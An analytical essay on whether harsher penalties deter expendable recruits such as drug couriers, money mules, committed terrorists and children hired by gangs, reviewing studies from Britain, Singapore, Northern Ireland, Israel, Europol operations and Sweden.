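The average sentence rose again in 2013, mainly because a larger share of offenders got more than ten years. The shift towards sentences under five years lasted. In a survey of judges that covered about 55 per cent of cases, roughly seven in ten offenders in a lesser role received four years or less. Mules with large loads benefited least. Of the 144 people in a lesser role, 12 still got five years or more, and most of those 12 had carried around five kilograms.

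Between 2011 and 2013 the number of people going to prison for these offences fell by 35 per cent. This is only weak evidence against a surge in couriers, because the number had been falling for years before the guideline, along with border seizures. It also counts only people who were caught, and many of those sentenced in 2012 must have set out before the guideline took effect. Recruits abroad may never have heard of it. The figures, which end in 2013, make a large surge unlikely, but a small one could easily have gone unnoticed.

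The Californian estimate would predict only a small surge. The average sentence fell by 18 months between 2011 and 2012. If couriers on flights to Britain charge the same $1,200 per year of sentence as drivers at the Mexican border, the drop would have saved a recruiter $1,800 per courier. With only a few hundred people going to prison each year, the effect of such a saving would be hard to detect.

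The guideline also changed how courts treat vulnerable couriers. Under the old approach, judges sentencing Class A importers largely disregarded illness, dependent children and other personal circumstances. According to Fleetwood and colleagues, this was apparently to discourage traffickers from recruiting vulnerable people. The reasoning makes sense if longer sentences force recruiters to pay couriers more, because shorter sentences for vulnerable people would then make them cheaper to hire. Since 2012, judges have been able to give a shorter sentence to someone whose vulnerability a recruiter exploited. Fleetwood and colleagues have no data on whether recruiters responded, but recruiters were already using poor and vulnerable couriers under the old rule, so its severity had not made those couriers too expensive to hire.

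Fleetwood and colleagues do think that smugglers who own their drugs may adjust the weight to stay below the guideline's thresholds. Bjerk and Mason saw a possible case of this in California, where an unusual number of methamphetamine loads weighed just under half a kilogram, the point at which a ten-year minimum begins. If the smugglers were trying to get shorter sentences, they failed. The 11 people with loads just below the threshold got 56 months on average, compared with 41 months for the 46 people with slightly heavier loads. Cocaine and marijuana loads did not cluster below their own thresholds.

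### The death penalty in Singapore

Singapore's government argues that a severe enough penalty does make traffickers carry less. Trafficking more than 15 grams of heroin has carried a mandatory death sentence there since 1975. In 1990 the government extended the penalty to trafficking more than 1.2 kilograms of opium or more than 500 grams of cannabis. The Ministry of Home Affairs says that over the next four years the average weight of opium trafficked fell by 66 per cent, and that cannabis traffickers became 15 to 19 percentage points less likely to exceed the capital threshold. Hands Off Cain's *Singapore: Minister for Home Affairs Shanmugam* reports the minister's explanation that traffickers brought in smaller amounts to avoid the death sentence.

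In *Singapore's death penalty for drug trafficking*, a review for the website Academia SG, Sato (2023) finds the evidence much weaker than officials claim. Her *Appendix: Detailed comments* (2023) gives the figures behind the claims. The average opium load fell from 40.7 to 13.7 kilograms, but the lower figure was still 11 times the capital threshold, so a trafficker who cut his load that far would have faced the same mandatory death sentence. The share of opium traffickers above the threshold fell only from 80 to 78 per cent. With just 25 traffickers before the change and 28 after it, a few very large loads could account for the difference in the averages. Sato adds that demand for opium may have declined.

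The share of cannabis traffickers above the threshold barely changed either, going from 25 to 24 per cent. The fall of 15 to 19 points appears only when the ministry's researcher compares them with the control group, heroin traffickers, who had faced the death penalty all along. The researcher does not report the heroin figures, but if the cannabis share fell by one point and the gap between the two drugs changed by 15, the share of heroin traffickers above their own threshold must have risen by about 14 points. The government's best evidence for the death penalty therefore depends on a rise in the share of heroin traffickers who trafficked enough to face it.

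The comparison can still be valid if cannabis traffickers would have followed the same trend without the new law. Sato doubts this because the markets for the two drugs may move independently. The ministry's researcher mentions tests that supported the assumption but does not show the results. The 15-point estimate is statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level, a looser standard than the usual 5 per cent. The data also cover only traffickers the authorities caught.

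Sato suggests counting the traffickers who carried just less than the capital amount, to see whether they knew the threshold and avoided it. The count would need the weights the police recorded, because the amounts on charge sheets can be too low. The Leader of the Opposition's *Commentary on Singapore Drug Laws* (2022) explains that before 2013 prosecutors often charged people with trafficking 14.99 grams of heroin when they had carried more, so that the mandatory death sentence would not apply.

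The government also cites public opinion. In 2024 the ministry surveyed 12,000 people in six cities in the region, and over 80% believed Singapore's death penalty was an "effective deterrent" (Mothership, 2025). But most respondents had presumably never thought of carrying drugs, and they were guessing how the penalty affects those who do. A columnist in The Diplomat (2024) calls the deterrence claim "neither provable nor disprovable", which goes too far, because the effect of the 1990 changes could be tested properly if the ministry published the individual cases.

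Ministry staff surveyed a more relevant group, 163 men in prison for drug trafficking and 134 in prison for other offences. Traffickers who said they had limited the amounts they sold knew more about the penalties than those who had not. Sato objects that the researchers do not say whether the non-traffickers had ever been tempted to traffic, and that they have not published the questionnaire.

The survey also gives more support to the certainty of punishment as a deterrent than to its severity. The non-traffickers rated the chance of getting caught higher than the traffickers did, but the groups did not differ significantly in how severe they thought the punishment was. All the men were answering after a conviction, which may have affected how they remembered their earlier expectations.

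In interviews and group discussions for the same research, some prisoners described both need and optimism. One unemployed man said he had taken the offer without much thought because the money would help him survive for a while. Another said he knew the penalty was severe, but people like him told themselves they might be lucky.

Since 2013, Singapore has spared some drug couriers the death penalty if they give the authorities substantive help. This could make a courier's arrest harmful to the recruiter, because a courier who may hang has a strong reason to say what he knows. But the rule favours couriers who know something useful, and a careful recruiter tells his couriers as little as possible.

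## Recruits who believe in the cause, including lone attackers

A trafficker has to pay a courier more when the courier's risk goes up, but a movement that recruits believers may not have to pay them at all, because the recruits want the same result as the people who send them.

Becker's model can include recruits who believe in the cause, because it counts the satisfaction of serving a cause as income. Suppose a man values a successful attack as much as £1 million, and a conviction would be as bad for him as losing £500,000. He goes ahead even if he is certain to be caught. A court cannot easily raise the penalty enough to change his mind, because it can take only what he has to lose, and he may value the cause more than that.

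Many terrorists do not think of themselves as criminals. The criminologist LaFree writes in *Toward a Criminology of Terrorism* that they often believe they are making sacrifices for a noble purpose. Most are also not poor. In a separate article, LaFree cites Russell and Miller, who profiled more than 350 members and leaders of 18 terrorist groups and found that most had middle-class backgrounds. Sageman found the same for about three quarters of 172 members of Islamic terrorist groups. Such people joined even though prison would cost them more than it would cost a poor courier by Becker's measure, which counts lost earnings.

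### How commitment weakens a threat

The cause can matter more to a recruit than the penalty. In *Moving Beyond Deterrence*, Dugan and Chenoweth (2012) apply Becker's equation to terrorism and point out that the gain includes progress for the whole movement as well as personal status, while the penalty falls on one person. Suicide attackers accept death in advance, so courts cannot deter them by threatening a heavier penalty.

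Some believers may not weigh the penalty at all. Psychologists use the term "sacred values" for commitments that people refuse to trade for money or comfort. Someone who holds a sacred value may find the comparison in Becker's condition insulting and refuse to make it, in which case a twenty-year sentence deters him no more than a five-year one.

Punishment can also confer honour. Write h for the value a recruit places on the respect he would earn among his own people by going to prison. Becker's condition for offending then becomes

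G > p × (f − h)

Any honour a recruit gains from being convicted offsets part of the burden of the sentence. If the honour (h) is larger than that burden (f), prison is a net reward, and a higher chance of conviction makes him more willing to act.

Finally, punishment can bring in new recruits, an effect criminologists call backlash. If the arrest of one man persuades two of his neighbours to join, the recruiters gain more people than they lost. Dugan and Chenoweth think some organisations probably provoke repression on purpose, because it destroys any goodwill between the government and the people they recruit from.

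Researchers have rarely tested these ideas well. *Research on Terrorism and Countering Terrorism* (LaFree and Dugan, 2009) cites a review by Lum, Kennedy and Sherley of more than 20,000 articles on terrorism published between 1971 and 2004. Only seven of those articles were even moderately rigorous evaluations of a policy. The best later studies mostly cover military and police action in two long conflicts, so they provide only indirect evidence about the effects of sentencing one believer.

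### British measures in Northern Ireland

*The Impact of British Counterterrorist Strategies on Political Violence in Northern Ireland* (LaFree, Dugan and Korte, 2009) examined six measures that the British government took between 1969 and 1992. It used a Cox proportional hazard model to estimate how the risk of another attack changed after each measure. The risk should fall after a measure that deters attacks and rise after one that provokes a backlash.

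Three of the six measures preceded a higher risk of attacks by Irish republicans, who wanted to end British rule in Northern Ireland. According to a summary by the Crime and Justice Research Alliance, these were the internment of nearly 2,000 suspects without trial, a policy of treating jailed terrorists as criminals instead of political prisoners while giving local police responsibility for security, and the shooting of three members of the Irish Republican Army (IRA) in Gibraltar. Two other measures had no apparent effect. Only Operation Motorman, a surge of more than 30,000 troops, preceded a significant fall in the risk.

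Locking up so many suspects should have prevented some attacks through incapacitation alone, so if internment caused the increase, it must have provoked more violence than it prevented. But governments tend to take such measures when violence is already getting worse, so some of the increase might have come anyway. Six measures in more than twenty years are also too few to separate the effect of each from everything else that was happening.

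The policy towards prisoners was meant to remove the honour from punishment. Republican prisoners fought it, and in 1981 ten of them died on hunger strike for political status. Voters elected one of them, Bobby Sands, to Parliament during his strike. The government could decide what to call the prisoners, but h depended on what their own community thought of them.

Operation Motorman fits the research on ordinary crime better than the other measures do, because troops on the streets make it more likely that an attacker will be stopped, much as police do when they act as sentinels. But Dugan and Chenoweth cite Peroff and Hewitt's finding that a larger British troop presence led to more rioting between 1968 and 1973. None of the four measures that the Alliance names as having an effect involved longer prison sentences, so we cannot tell from the study whether longer sentences for IRA members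 would have deterred or provoked anyone.

### Repression and conciliation in Israel

Dugan and Chenoweth studied far more government actions than LaFree and colleagues. They used software to search 243,448 Reuters articles for Israeli actions towards Palestinians and other non-state groups between June 1987 and December 2004. Research assistants then checked every result by hand, because the software had made mistakes in about 30 per cent of them. The final list had 6,070 actions, over 90 per cent of them towards Palestinians. Dugan and Chenoweth placed each one on a seven-point scale from full concessions to deadly force, and compared the number of actions in each month with the number of Palestinian attacks in the next.

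The period covers two Palestinian uprisings (the First and Second Intifadas) and the calmer years between them, after the Oslo peace accords. Dugan and Chenoweth controlled for the number of attacks in the previous four months, because attacks tend to come in waves and Israel responds to them. They left out 1993 because the boxes of that year's attack records had been lost.

More repression did not significantly reduce attacks in the following month in any of the three periods. Dugan and Chenoweth estimate that during the Second Intifada, from 2000, ten extra repressive actions in a month meant about 23 per cent more attacks in the next, while five extra conciliatory actions meant about 24 per cent fewer. In the earlier periods, attacks rose after a few concessions and fell only after many. Dugan and Chenoweth suggest that Palestinians may have doubted Israel's sincerity when it made only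 a few.

"Repression" here includes arrests and missile strikes, but also threats and pessimistic comments by officials. Dugan and Chenoweth conclude that backlash is especially likely when innocent people suffer, but their figures for the Second Intifada show little difference between actions against suspects and those that affected Palestinians in general, such as curfews. Each action against a suspect raised the next month's attacks by an estimated 2.1 per cent, and each action against the general population by 2.0 per cent. Only the estimate for the general population is statistically significant, probably because Israel took over three times as many such actions, which makes the estimate more precise.

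The estimate for suspects ranges from a reduction in attacks of about 1 per cent per action to an increase of nearly 6 per cent, so arresting the right people could still have a small deterrent effect. In the years after Oslo, however, attacks were more frequent after months in which Israel had taken a few repressive actions against suspects.

Raids may also seem to cause attacks that were already planned. If Israeli intelligence learned that a group was planning attacks, the army might make more raids that month, and the attacks it failed to stop would come the next month. Controlling for past attacks does not solve this problem, because the army would have been responding to attacks that had not yet happened. Concessions raise a similar doubt, since a government may find them easier to make when it expects calm.

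Harsh repression sometimes works. Dugan and Chenoweth cite Lyall's finding that indiscriminate violence in Chechnya reduced insurgent attacks by about 24 per cent over three months. Other researchers they cite found that repression worked briefly and then backfired. Rasler, for instance, found that repression during the Iranian Revolution reduced protests in the short run but increased them later.

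### Punishing the family

If a believer is willing to die, a government may try to threaten something else he cares about. Israel's army did this by demolishing the homes of Palestinians involved in attacks, including those who planned an attack or sent the attacker. It also demolished houses because of their location, whether or not the residents had done anything, for example to clear a strip of land along the border between Gaza and Egypt. *Counter-Suicide-Terrorism* (Benmelech, Berrebi and Klor, 2015) compares the effects of these punitive and precautionary demolitions during the Second Intifada.

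Benmelech and colleagues had records of 628 punitive demolitions and of the home towns of all 150 suicide attackers from late 2000 to the end of 2005. The most violent districts had both the most attackers and the most demolitions, so simply comparing districts with one another would be misleading. The researchers instead compared each district with itself in different months, and allowed for differences between years.

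One extra punitive demolition reduced the expected number of suicide attackers from a district in the following month by about 6 per cent. An increase of one standard deviation, or about two houses, reduced it by 11.7 per cent. A one-standard-deviation increase in precautionary demolitions, or about eight houses, raised the number by 48.7 per cent. Each extra day of curfew also raised the next month's number by about 6 per cent. Benmelech and colleagues conclude that violence deters attacks when it is directed at the guilty and backfires otherwise.

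The evidence that precautionary demolitions backfired is weaker than the large percentage suggests. The records cover only 2004 and 2005, when there were no more than 28 suicide attackers. The effect is statistically significant only if the analysis leaves out Rafah, a Gaza city where the army demolished 619 houses in nine months. It also loses significance when Benmelech and colleagues count attackers by town or village instead of by district.

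The deterrent effect of punitive demolitions is more robust, but it was small and faded after the first month. Demolitions in one district had no significant effect on attackers from other districts, although the army applied the policy everywhere. Someone calculating the risk to his parents' house should have taken a demolition in the next district into account too. Benmelech and colleagues suggest that attackers may have been short-sighted. They also mention Ginges and Atran's theory that humiliation makes people passive. If that explains the drop in attacks, people living near the ruins were held back by humiliation rather than fear of a penalty, and the effect is not deterrence in Becker's sense.

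Part of the effect may also have come from arrests, since the army often demolished the homes of people it had detained. Benmelech and colleagues rule out the explanation that the army had killed or detained potential attackers. When they excluded the 20 cases in which the army demolished a house in direct retaliation for a recent attack, the effect remained, and in the remaining months there was almost no correlation between demolitions and Palestinian deaths. But they had no figures on arrests by district.

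The policy could also have deterred recruiters. Of the 114 attackers whose local commander was known, 103 came from the same district as that commander. A commander who planned an attack could lose his own house, whereas an investor who sends a drug courier to another continent does not run that risk.

The demolitions harmed many innocent people. Thirty attackers came from Nablus, more than from anywhere else, at a rate of about one every two months. If the estimated effect is right, preventing one attacker at that rate would have taken roughly 35 demolitions spread over time, and about 230 people would have lost their homes. The average suicide attack killed three or four people. Human rights organisations argued before Israel's Supreme Court that the policy was a war crime because it punished people for what others had done, but the court repeatedly declined to interfere.

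*Deterrence, Terrorism, and American Values* argues that terrorists could be deterred, but only by measures so harsh that they would conflict with American ideas of justice. Benmelech and colleagues write that even effective measures had only a limited influence on suicide attacks, and they think politics better explains why such campaigns begin and end.

### Lone attackers

A lone attacker acts without orders, though often under the influence of people he has found online. The recruiter, if there is one, may be a propagandist who has never heard of him. The attacker's arrest does not harm the propagandist, who did not have to look for him and does not have to look for a replacement.

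Gill (2019) reports in *Lone Actor Terrorism and the Internet* that about 82 per cent of lone actors learned from virtual sources when preparing, while 16 per cent had some hands-on training. Investigators found bomb-making manuals in the offender's home or among his property in 71 per cent of cases. These percentages would fit a sample of only 49 people, so they are rough.

About 45 per cent of the attackers became more careful about security as they planned, for instance by using encryption. The figure was 67 per cent among jihadists and 18 per cent among right-wing extremists. These precautions show that many attackers wanted to avoid detection, but not that they feared prison. Even an attacker who expects to die in the attack has to avoid arrest until then. More police attention might stop or delay him, while a longer sentence would add to a penalty he does not expect to serve.

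Gill also found that 35 per cent had written online that they wanted to copy other terrorists. The men they admired were presumably dead or in prison, which had not put them off. A notorious attacker's trial may make such people think of the honour he has gained as much as the penalty.

Backlash is probably a smaller danger with lone attackers than it was in Northern Ireland or the Palestinian territories, where whole communities had reason to see arrests as attacks on themselves. A man who was radicalised alone may have admirers online, but his neighbours are unlikely to take up arms when the police arrest him. The findings on internment and curfews therefore don't give a strong reason to fear that ordinary prosecutions of lone attackers will provoke a backlash.

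### Deterring a method or a target

A believer who can't be frightened away from the cause can still be cautious about how he serves it. *Terrorist Decision Making*, an article from CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, summarises what Gill and his co-authors learned from more than 80 autobiographies by terrorists. Some terrorists planned extensively and others very little, and how much they planned could depend on what they thought the police were doing. They chose their targets and weapons deliberately. *Terrorist Decision Making in the Context of Risk* (Gill, Marchment and colleagues, 2020) concludes that terrorists of many ideologies weigh risk continuously and rationally. However, autobiographies leave out anyone who died before writing one, and those who did write one may have wanted to seem more rational than they were.

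Because of this caution, the police can influence what believers do without changing what they want. The drawback is displacement, in which people switch to another method or target. Dugan and Chenoweth cite Enders and Sandler, who found that airport metal detectors reduced hijackings but other hostage-taking then increased. Blocking a method can still be worthwhile if the alternatives are harder or do less harm.

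Making an attack likely to fail also reduces what the believer expects to gain. Write c for the value he places on a successful attack and r for the chance that it succeeds. If failure is worth nothing to him, he acts when

r × c > p × f

A man who values success at £1 million and conviction at minus £500,000 will act if both are certain. If his chance of success falls to 30 per cent, the attack is worth £300,000 to him, less than he loses by being convicted, so he should give up even though his commitment and the sentence are unchanged. *Managing Non-State Threats with Cumulative Deterrence-by-Denial* (Kirchofer, 2017) considers a strategy of this kind, which aims to make attacks seem impossible, too risky or not worth carrying out, in Israel's long experience with armed groups in neighbouring territories.

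The calculation changes if even a failed attack brings rewards. Kirchofer cites Audrey Kurth Cronin's argument that terrorist groups sustain themselves through whatever their sympathisers regard as a success, which can be far less than achieving their strategic aim. An attacker who will become famous just for trying has less reason to care about r.

### The case for long sentences

Long sentences can be defended even if they never deter a committed attacker. A bomber who still wants to kill is far more dangerous than a student who lends out his bank account, and preventing even one attack may justify a long time in custody. The benefit of holding the bomber for an extra year depends on the chance that he would attack during that year if released, which falls if he loses faith in the cause or grows too old.

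Arrests seem to prevent attacks. In a study cited by Benmelech and colleagues, Kaplan and others found that arrests of Palestinian suspects were associated with significantly fewer suicide attacks, and targeted killings with more. Kaplan's study only compared different periods, so other changes in the same years may explain part of the result. The finding supports catching people before they act, but offers little evidence on whether they should then serve five years or twenty.

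A long sentence might deter the people around the attacker instead. As LaFree notes, most countries punish those who give money to a terrorist organisation or work for it as a driver or accountant. A driver who cares less about the cause than the bomber has more reason to fear prison, and a bomber without a driver may have to give up. Israeli officials reported that relatives of would-be suicide attackers had contacted the army to stop an attack and save the family's house. These are only anecdotes from officials who were defending the policy, but they make it plausible that a threat can sway people close to an attacker who ignores it.

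The threat can also discourage the same people from coming forward. A mother who suspects her son is planning an attack may call the police if she expects them to stop him, but hesitate if she expects him to spend thirty years in prison. A friend who has already lent the attacker money or driven him somewhere has reason to fear prosecution and keep quiet, like a money mule who learns the truth too late.

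People who sympathise with the cause but have not decided to act may be the easiest to deter. The Russian opponents of the war who set fires were acting on conviction, and by 2024 they had almost stopped. The long sentences may have deterred some of them, though they may have had other reasons for stopping.

Governments can give people with doubts a reason to leave a group as well as a reason not to join. Dugan and Chenoweth describe how Italy offered leniency to members of the Red Brigades, a left-wing terrorist group, whose information led to the capture of other members. Spain pardoned imprisoned members of the Basque group ETA who publicly renounced the organisation and its violence. As with Singapore's couriers, a heavy sentence can strengthen such an offer, but only if the prisoner has useful information and believes the government will keep its word. A lone attacker who took his instructions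 from a website may have no accomplices to identify.

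## What happens after an arrest: replacement and the use of children

Some recruits will take the job whatever the penalty, and the police will catch some of them. The easier these recruits are to replace, the less their arrest hurts the recruiter.

After an arrest, the recruiter looks for a replacement at the current fee, much as a lawful employer would, and has to offer more if nobody accepts. Suppose the gang that moves stolen savings through students' bank accounts pays ten students £500 each, and the police arrest five of them. If a hundred others would accept £500, the gang replaces the five at the old fee and loses only the time it spends looking. If only two others would accept £500 and everyone else wants £800, the gang must pay three of the five replacements an extra £300 each. If nobody else will do the work for any fee the gang can afford, the arrests halve its business.

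Students who hear about the arrests may also want more money for the risk, as the Californian couriers seem to have done. The gang would then have to pay more for every mule, including those it would have hired anyway.

### The cost of a completed act

A recruiter who can replace people cares less about any one of them than about what it costs him to get the job done. Write c for what he spends on each attempt, including the search for a recruit, any fee he pays in advance and any goods he stands to lose. Write q for the chance that somebody stops the attempt before it succeeds. If he keeps trying until one attempt works, he needs N attempts on average. He always makes one attempt, and with probability q it fails and leaves him where he started, so

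N = 1 + qN

This gives N = 1/(1 − q), and since each attempt costs c, the average cost of a completed act is

c / (1 − q)

| Chance that an attempt is stopped (q) | Average number of attempts | Cost of a completed act |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 | 1.05c |
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.25c |
| 90% | 10 | 10c |

Stopping a few more attempts makes little difference when most succeed, but a great deal when most already fail. Police who raise q from 5 to 20 per cent stop four times as many attempts but raise the recruiter's costs by less than a fifth. Raising q from 90 to 95 per cent doubles the cost from 10c to 20c.

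The recruiter should give up once a completed act costs more than it is worth to him. If it is worth V, that happens when

q > 1 − c/V

A gang that makes £10,000 from each successful transfer and spends £1,000 on each attempt stays profitable until the authorities stop nine attempts in ten. If it spends only £100 on each attempt, the authorities have to stop 99 in 100. Cheap recruits therefore make a recruiter harder to put out of business, even for effective police.

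An arrest after the act doesn't change q. If a student forwards the pensioner's savings on Monday and the police arrest him on Friday, the gang already has the money. His arrest can still raise c, either because other students now demand more pay or because the gang had planned to use him again. If the gang spends s to find and prepare a mule who makes n transfers before his arrest, recruitment costs s/n per transfer. Catching him after two transfers instead of ten makes s/n five times as large. But if the gang planned to use him only once, n is one whether or not the police catch him, so the arrest doesn't raise s/n.

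The formula assumes that one attempt has no effect on the next. But a captured recruit may lead the police to others who work for the same recruiter, which raises q for all of them. A recruiter may also learn from a failed attempt and lower q. Since N is only an average, a recruiter with little money may run out of it before he succeeds.

### Dealers and burglars

Researchers have mostly studied replacement in drug markets. *The Crime Prevention Effects of Incarceration*, a chapter of the National Research Council's 2014 report on imprisonment, describes a Milwaukee street corner where police made 94 drug arrests within three months in the mid-1990s. A police officer said convictions were easy to win, but the market continued to thrive.

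We can't tell from one corner how much bigger the market would have been without the arrests. But the committee says that research on drug policy has consistently found that new recruits quickly replace arrested dealers. Anyone can start selling drugs with little money or training. The work pays badly and most dealers can expect to go to prison eventually. Young people with few other prospects still see a dealer's arrest as a chance to get work, because they tend to overestimate the pay and underestimate the risk, and they see the dealers who have got rich and stayed out of prison.

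Replacement can mislead researchers who follow individual offenders. As Roodman points out, a study may correctly find that imprisoned dealers commit fewer offences, even though drug sales in their neighbourhood hardly change. To learn whether prison reduced drug dealing, researchers have to look at the whole neighbourhood or market.

A shortage of dealers would tend to raise drug prices, because dealers who are harder to replace can charge more. Roodman reports an estimate by Kuziemko and Levitt that a 15-fold increase in the number of people imprisoned for drug crimes between 1980 and 2000 raised the street price of cocaine by 5 to 15 per cent. If they are right, not every new dealer was willing to work on the same terms as the one he replaced.

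But the effect was small given how much imprisonment had increased. If it was spread evenly, each doubling of the number of prisoners raised the price by between 1 and 4 per cent. Other changes in the market easily outweighed it. The committee cites a typical estimate that a pure gram of powder cocaine cost $400 in 1981 and less than $100 in 2007, though it warns that the data behind such estimates are sparse. Kuziemko and Levitt's figure also covers everyone in prison for drug crimes, including users, so it does not isolate the effect of locking up dealers.

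Prison can prevent more crime when no one takes the imprisoned offenders' place. Roodman thinks replacement is weaker among burglars, petty thieves and violent criminals, who seldom compete for a limited number of opportunities. He tentatively estimates that after California reduced imprisonment for less serious crimes in 2011, each year that someone spent outside prison instead of inside led to 6.7 more property crimes. Dutch courts began sentencing offenders with ten or more convictions to two years instead of two months. Most were older men with drug or alcohol problems who stole from shops. The committee reports Vollaard's finding that the longer sentences reduced crime considerably at first, but less as courts extended them to people with fewer convictions.

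When an expendable proxy goes to prison, he leaves a vacancy for his recruiter to fill, even if the crime was a theft or an assault, whereas a burglar who works for himself leaves none.

### Europol's money-mule operations

Since 2016, Europol, the European Union's police agency, has coordinated international operations against money mules under the name European Money Mule Action. The following figures are the worldwide results of five of these operations.

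| Year | Length of the operation | Mules identified | Recruiters identified | People arrested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | One week in November | 766 | 59 | 159 |
| 2020 | September to November | 4,031 | 227 | 422 |
| 2021 | Mid-September to November | 18,351 | 324 | 1,803 |
| 2022 | Mid-September to November | 8,755 | 222 | 2,469 |
| 2023 | Phases in June, October and November | 10,759 | 474 | 1,013 |

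One could argue from the last three rows that arrests deter mules. Between 2021 and 2022, arrests rose by 37 per cent and the number of mules identified fell by half. In 2023, arrests fell by 59 per cent and the number identified rose by 23 per cent.

But the number of mules the authorities identify depends on how hard they look, and their searches differed from year to year. *159 arrests and 766 money mules identified in global action week* (2017), from the Spanish banking association AEB, covers only five days, whereas the operation that the European Banking Federation (2020) announced lasted about three months. Around 400 banks and financial institutions took part in 2021, according to Europol's *European Money Mule Action leads to 1 803 arrests* (2021). Europol's *2 469 money mules arrested in worldwide crackdown against money laundering* (2022) puts the number of institutions at about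 1,800, and the European Banking Federation's *Paper trail ends in jail time for 1013 money mules* puts it at 2,822. The participating countries also changed each year.

The Italian police identified more mules in 2022 than in 2021, even though the worldwide total halved. Polizia di Stato's *EMMA 7* reports 356 for 2021, and their *Operazione "Emma 8"* reports 653 for 2022. The Italian count rose with each operation, from 170 in *Operazione alto Impatto "EMMA 5" contro i money mules* to 879 in *EMMA 9*. The rise could mean that more Italians were becoming mules despite the arrests, or that the police and banks were getting better at finding them.

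A student also can't work out his chance of being caught from the number of arrests. A thousand arrests mean a 10 per cent chance if there were 10,000 mules and a 1 per cent chance if there were 100,000, and nobody knows how many mules the police missed. The fees that mules ask for would be better evidence, because recruiters should have to pay more if arrests frightened people or used up the supply of willing ones. Researchers could also repeat the Dutch experiment with fake recruitment advertisements, publicising arrests in only some areas to see whether fewer people there click.

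The operations may still be worthwhile. Europol estimates that the 2021 operation prevented losses of €67.5 million, and victims who kept their money benefited even if it deterred no mules. Stopping transfers before the money leaves the account also raises q, which arresting the account holders later cannot do.

In most years, the authorities identified far more mules than recruiters, and in 2021 the ratio was 57 to 1. RUSI's *Whack-a-Mule*, a 2019 commentary from a British security think tank, notes that the 2018 operation led to the arrest of 168 mules but only the "identification" of 140 recruiters. Prosecutors must prove a recruiter's guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and arrested mules may be too frightened of the gang to give evidence.

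Some mules have little evidence to give. Daily Baltic's *Police arrest 11 suspected money mules and couriers in October* (2026) describes a Latvian man born in 1959 who collected cash from fraud victims and took it to addresses he received by phone or message. He told the police that a foreign company had offered him the job and that he had never met his employer. The other ten suspects included people under 18. A gang that can hire both teenagers and pensioners without meeting them has a large supply of replacements.

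### When mules are scarce

Arrested recruits may not be as easy to replace in online bank theft. In 2012, Microsoft researchers Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley argued that thieves had plenty of stolen passwords but too few mules to make use of them.

They argue that a thief who logs in to a stranger's account can send the money to another account, but the bank can trace it and take it back once the customer complains. The thief therefore needs a mule to receive the transfer and pass the money on in a form that no bank can recover, for instance by wiring cash abroad. When the bank reverses the original transfer, the mule has to make up the loss. In their view, the thief is really robbing the mule, who will not be useful for long.

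If that is right, the number of mules limits the number of thefts. Suppose a gang has a thousand stolen passwords and ten mules, each of whom can handle one theft. Removing five mules would prevent five thefts, while changing half the passwords would prevent none. Florêncio and Herley noted that criminals offered stolen bank logins for a small fraction of the money in the accounts, and took this as a sign that logins were plentiful and something else was scarce.

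The RUSI commentary offers some support. It cites research in which cybercriminals complained about the "incompetence and unreliability" of their mules. It also says recruiters seem to find most mules through people they already know, such as those they grew up with or met in prison, and that remote recruitment through job advertisements is less common. A recruiter who relies on acquaintances has fewer people to choose from and is easier to trace. But the commentary also quotes a proverb that no one is irreplaceable, and its author thinks the difficulty for the police is working out how much disruption an arrest causes.

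The two views are compatible, because mules can be scarce compared with stolen passwords and still be easy to replace one at a time. A gang that needs a week to find each new mule loses a week's thefts to an arrest, which may be a serious loss but not enough to close it down. Punishment has a better chance of working here than on a street corner in Milwaukee. If people knew about a penalty and it halved the number of willing mules, it could nearly halve the thefts.

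Recruiters have since found ways to need fewer willing people. According to Europol, some mules travel abroad to open accounts, so the gang can build up a stock for later use. The European Banking Federation reports that criminals have used AI to create false identities that pass a bank's checks for opening an account online. If a gang can do this reliably, the police have no mule to arrest.

### Recruiting people the law punishes least

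A recruiter who needs people can also look for those with the least to fear from a court. This is another form of displacement.

The Brussels Times' *Spain arrests dozen suspects in scheme abusing Ukrainian refugee women* describes a change of this kind. According to the authorities, a group of Ukrainians first opened bank accounts with the stolen personal data of Spanish citizens. Later it recruited women from areas of Ukraine badly damaged by the war. It sent them to Spain, where they had temporary protection. Members of the group went with them to open accounts and returned them to Ukraine soon afterwards. The group made an estimated €4.75 million by using the accounts for automated online betting.

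The police identified 55 women as victims and arrested twelve suspected organisers. Treating the women as victims was surely right, since the suspects controlled them and had even taken their refugee benefits. But it left the named account holders with little to fear from the law, and most were probably in another country by the time a bank noticed anything. The group may have chosen them because they were poor and easy to control, without thinking about the law, but such people are often also the ones a humane court would spare.

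Children are the clearest case. In Sweden, gangs have used social media and messaging apps to hire teenagers, some of them under 15, for shootings and bombings. Swedish law had long set the age of criminal responsibility at 15, so a court could not punish a younger child even for murder, and longer prison sentences did not apply to him. Social services could still take him into care, and he ran a considerable risk of being killed.

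Longer sentences for adults may make children whom courts cannot punish more attractive to recruiters. Suppose an adult thinks he has an even chance of being convicted of a shooting and would need £20,000 to compensate him for each year in prison. If parliament raises the sentence from ten years to fifteen, he will want another £50,000 for the job. A 14-year-old whom no court can punish has no reason to ask for more, so a gang that is willing to use children can avoid the whole increase.

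Real gangs have other reasons to choose children. A child may want to impress older members, may not grasp how dangerous the job is, and attracts less suspicion. This makes it hard to say how much of the recruitment is due to the law. Even if children and adults faced the same sentence, children would probably still be cheaper to recruit.

Europol responded in 2025 by setting up GRIMM, a Swedish-led task force to tackle "violence-as-a-service", in which criminals pay others to carry out attacks, and the recruitment of young people for it. In May 2026, the Greek news site Zougla reported that Turkish police had arrested a 29-year-old man whom German authorities suspect of instigating an attempted killing in Ludwigsburg in April 2025. His profile had appeared on the EU's most wanted list a few days before the arrest, as part of the task force's work.

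The arrest shows that the police can sometimes reach a recruiter in another country, although it took them a year. Somebody who can organise attacks across borders should also be harder to replace than a teenager who carries one out. But the National Academies' committee notes that gangs replace even leaders after arrests, so removing one organiser may only interrupt the work.

### Lowering the age of criminal responsibility

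Another response is to let courts punish younger children. In January 2026, the Swedish government proposed lowering the age of criminal responsibility from 15 to 13 for the most serious crimes, such as murder and bombings. The change might frighten 13- and 14-year-olds into refusing such jobs, or it might make them less useful to recruiters, for instance because a child facing prison has more reason to identify his recruiter to the police.

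Denmark lowered its age of criminal responsibility from 15 to 14 in July 2010 and reversed the change in March 2012. Using official records, the economist Anna Piil Damm and her colleagues found no sign that 14-year-olds committed less crime while courts could punish them. The 14-year-olds whom the police caught under the new rule were more likely to offend again, and did worse at school, than those caught before it.

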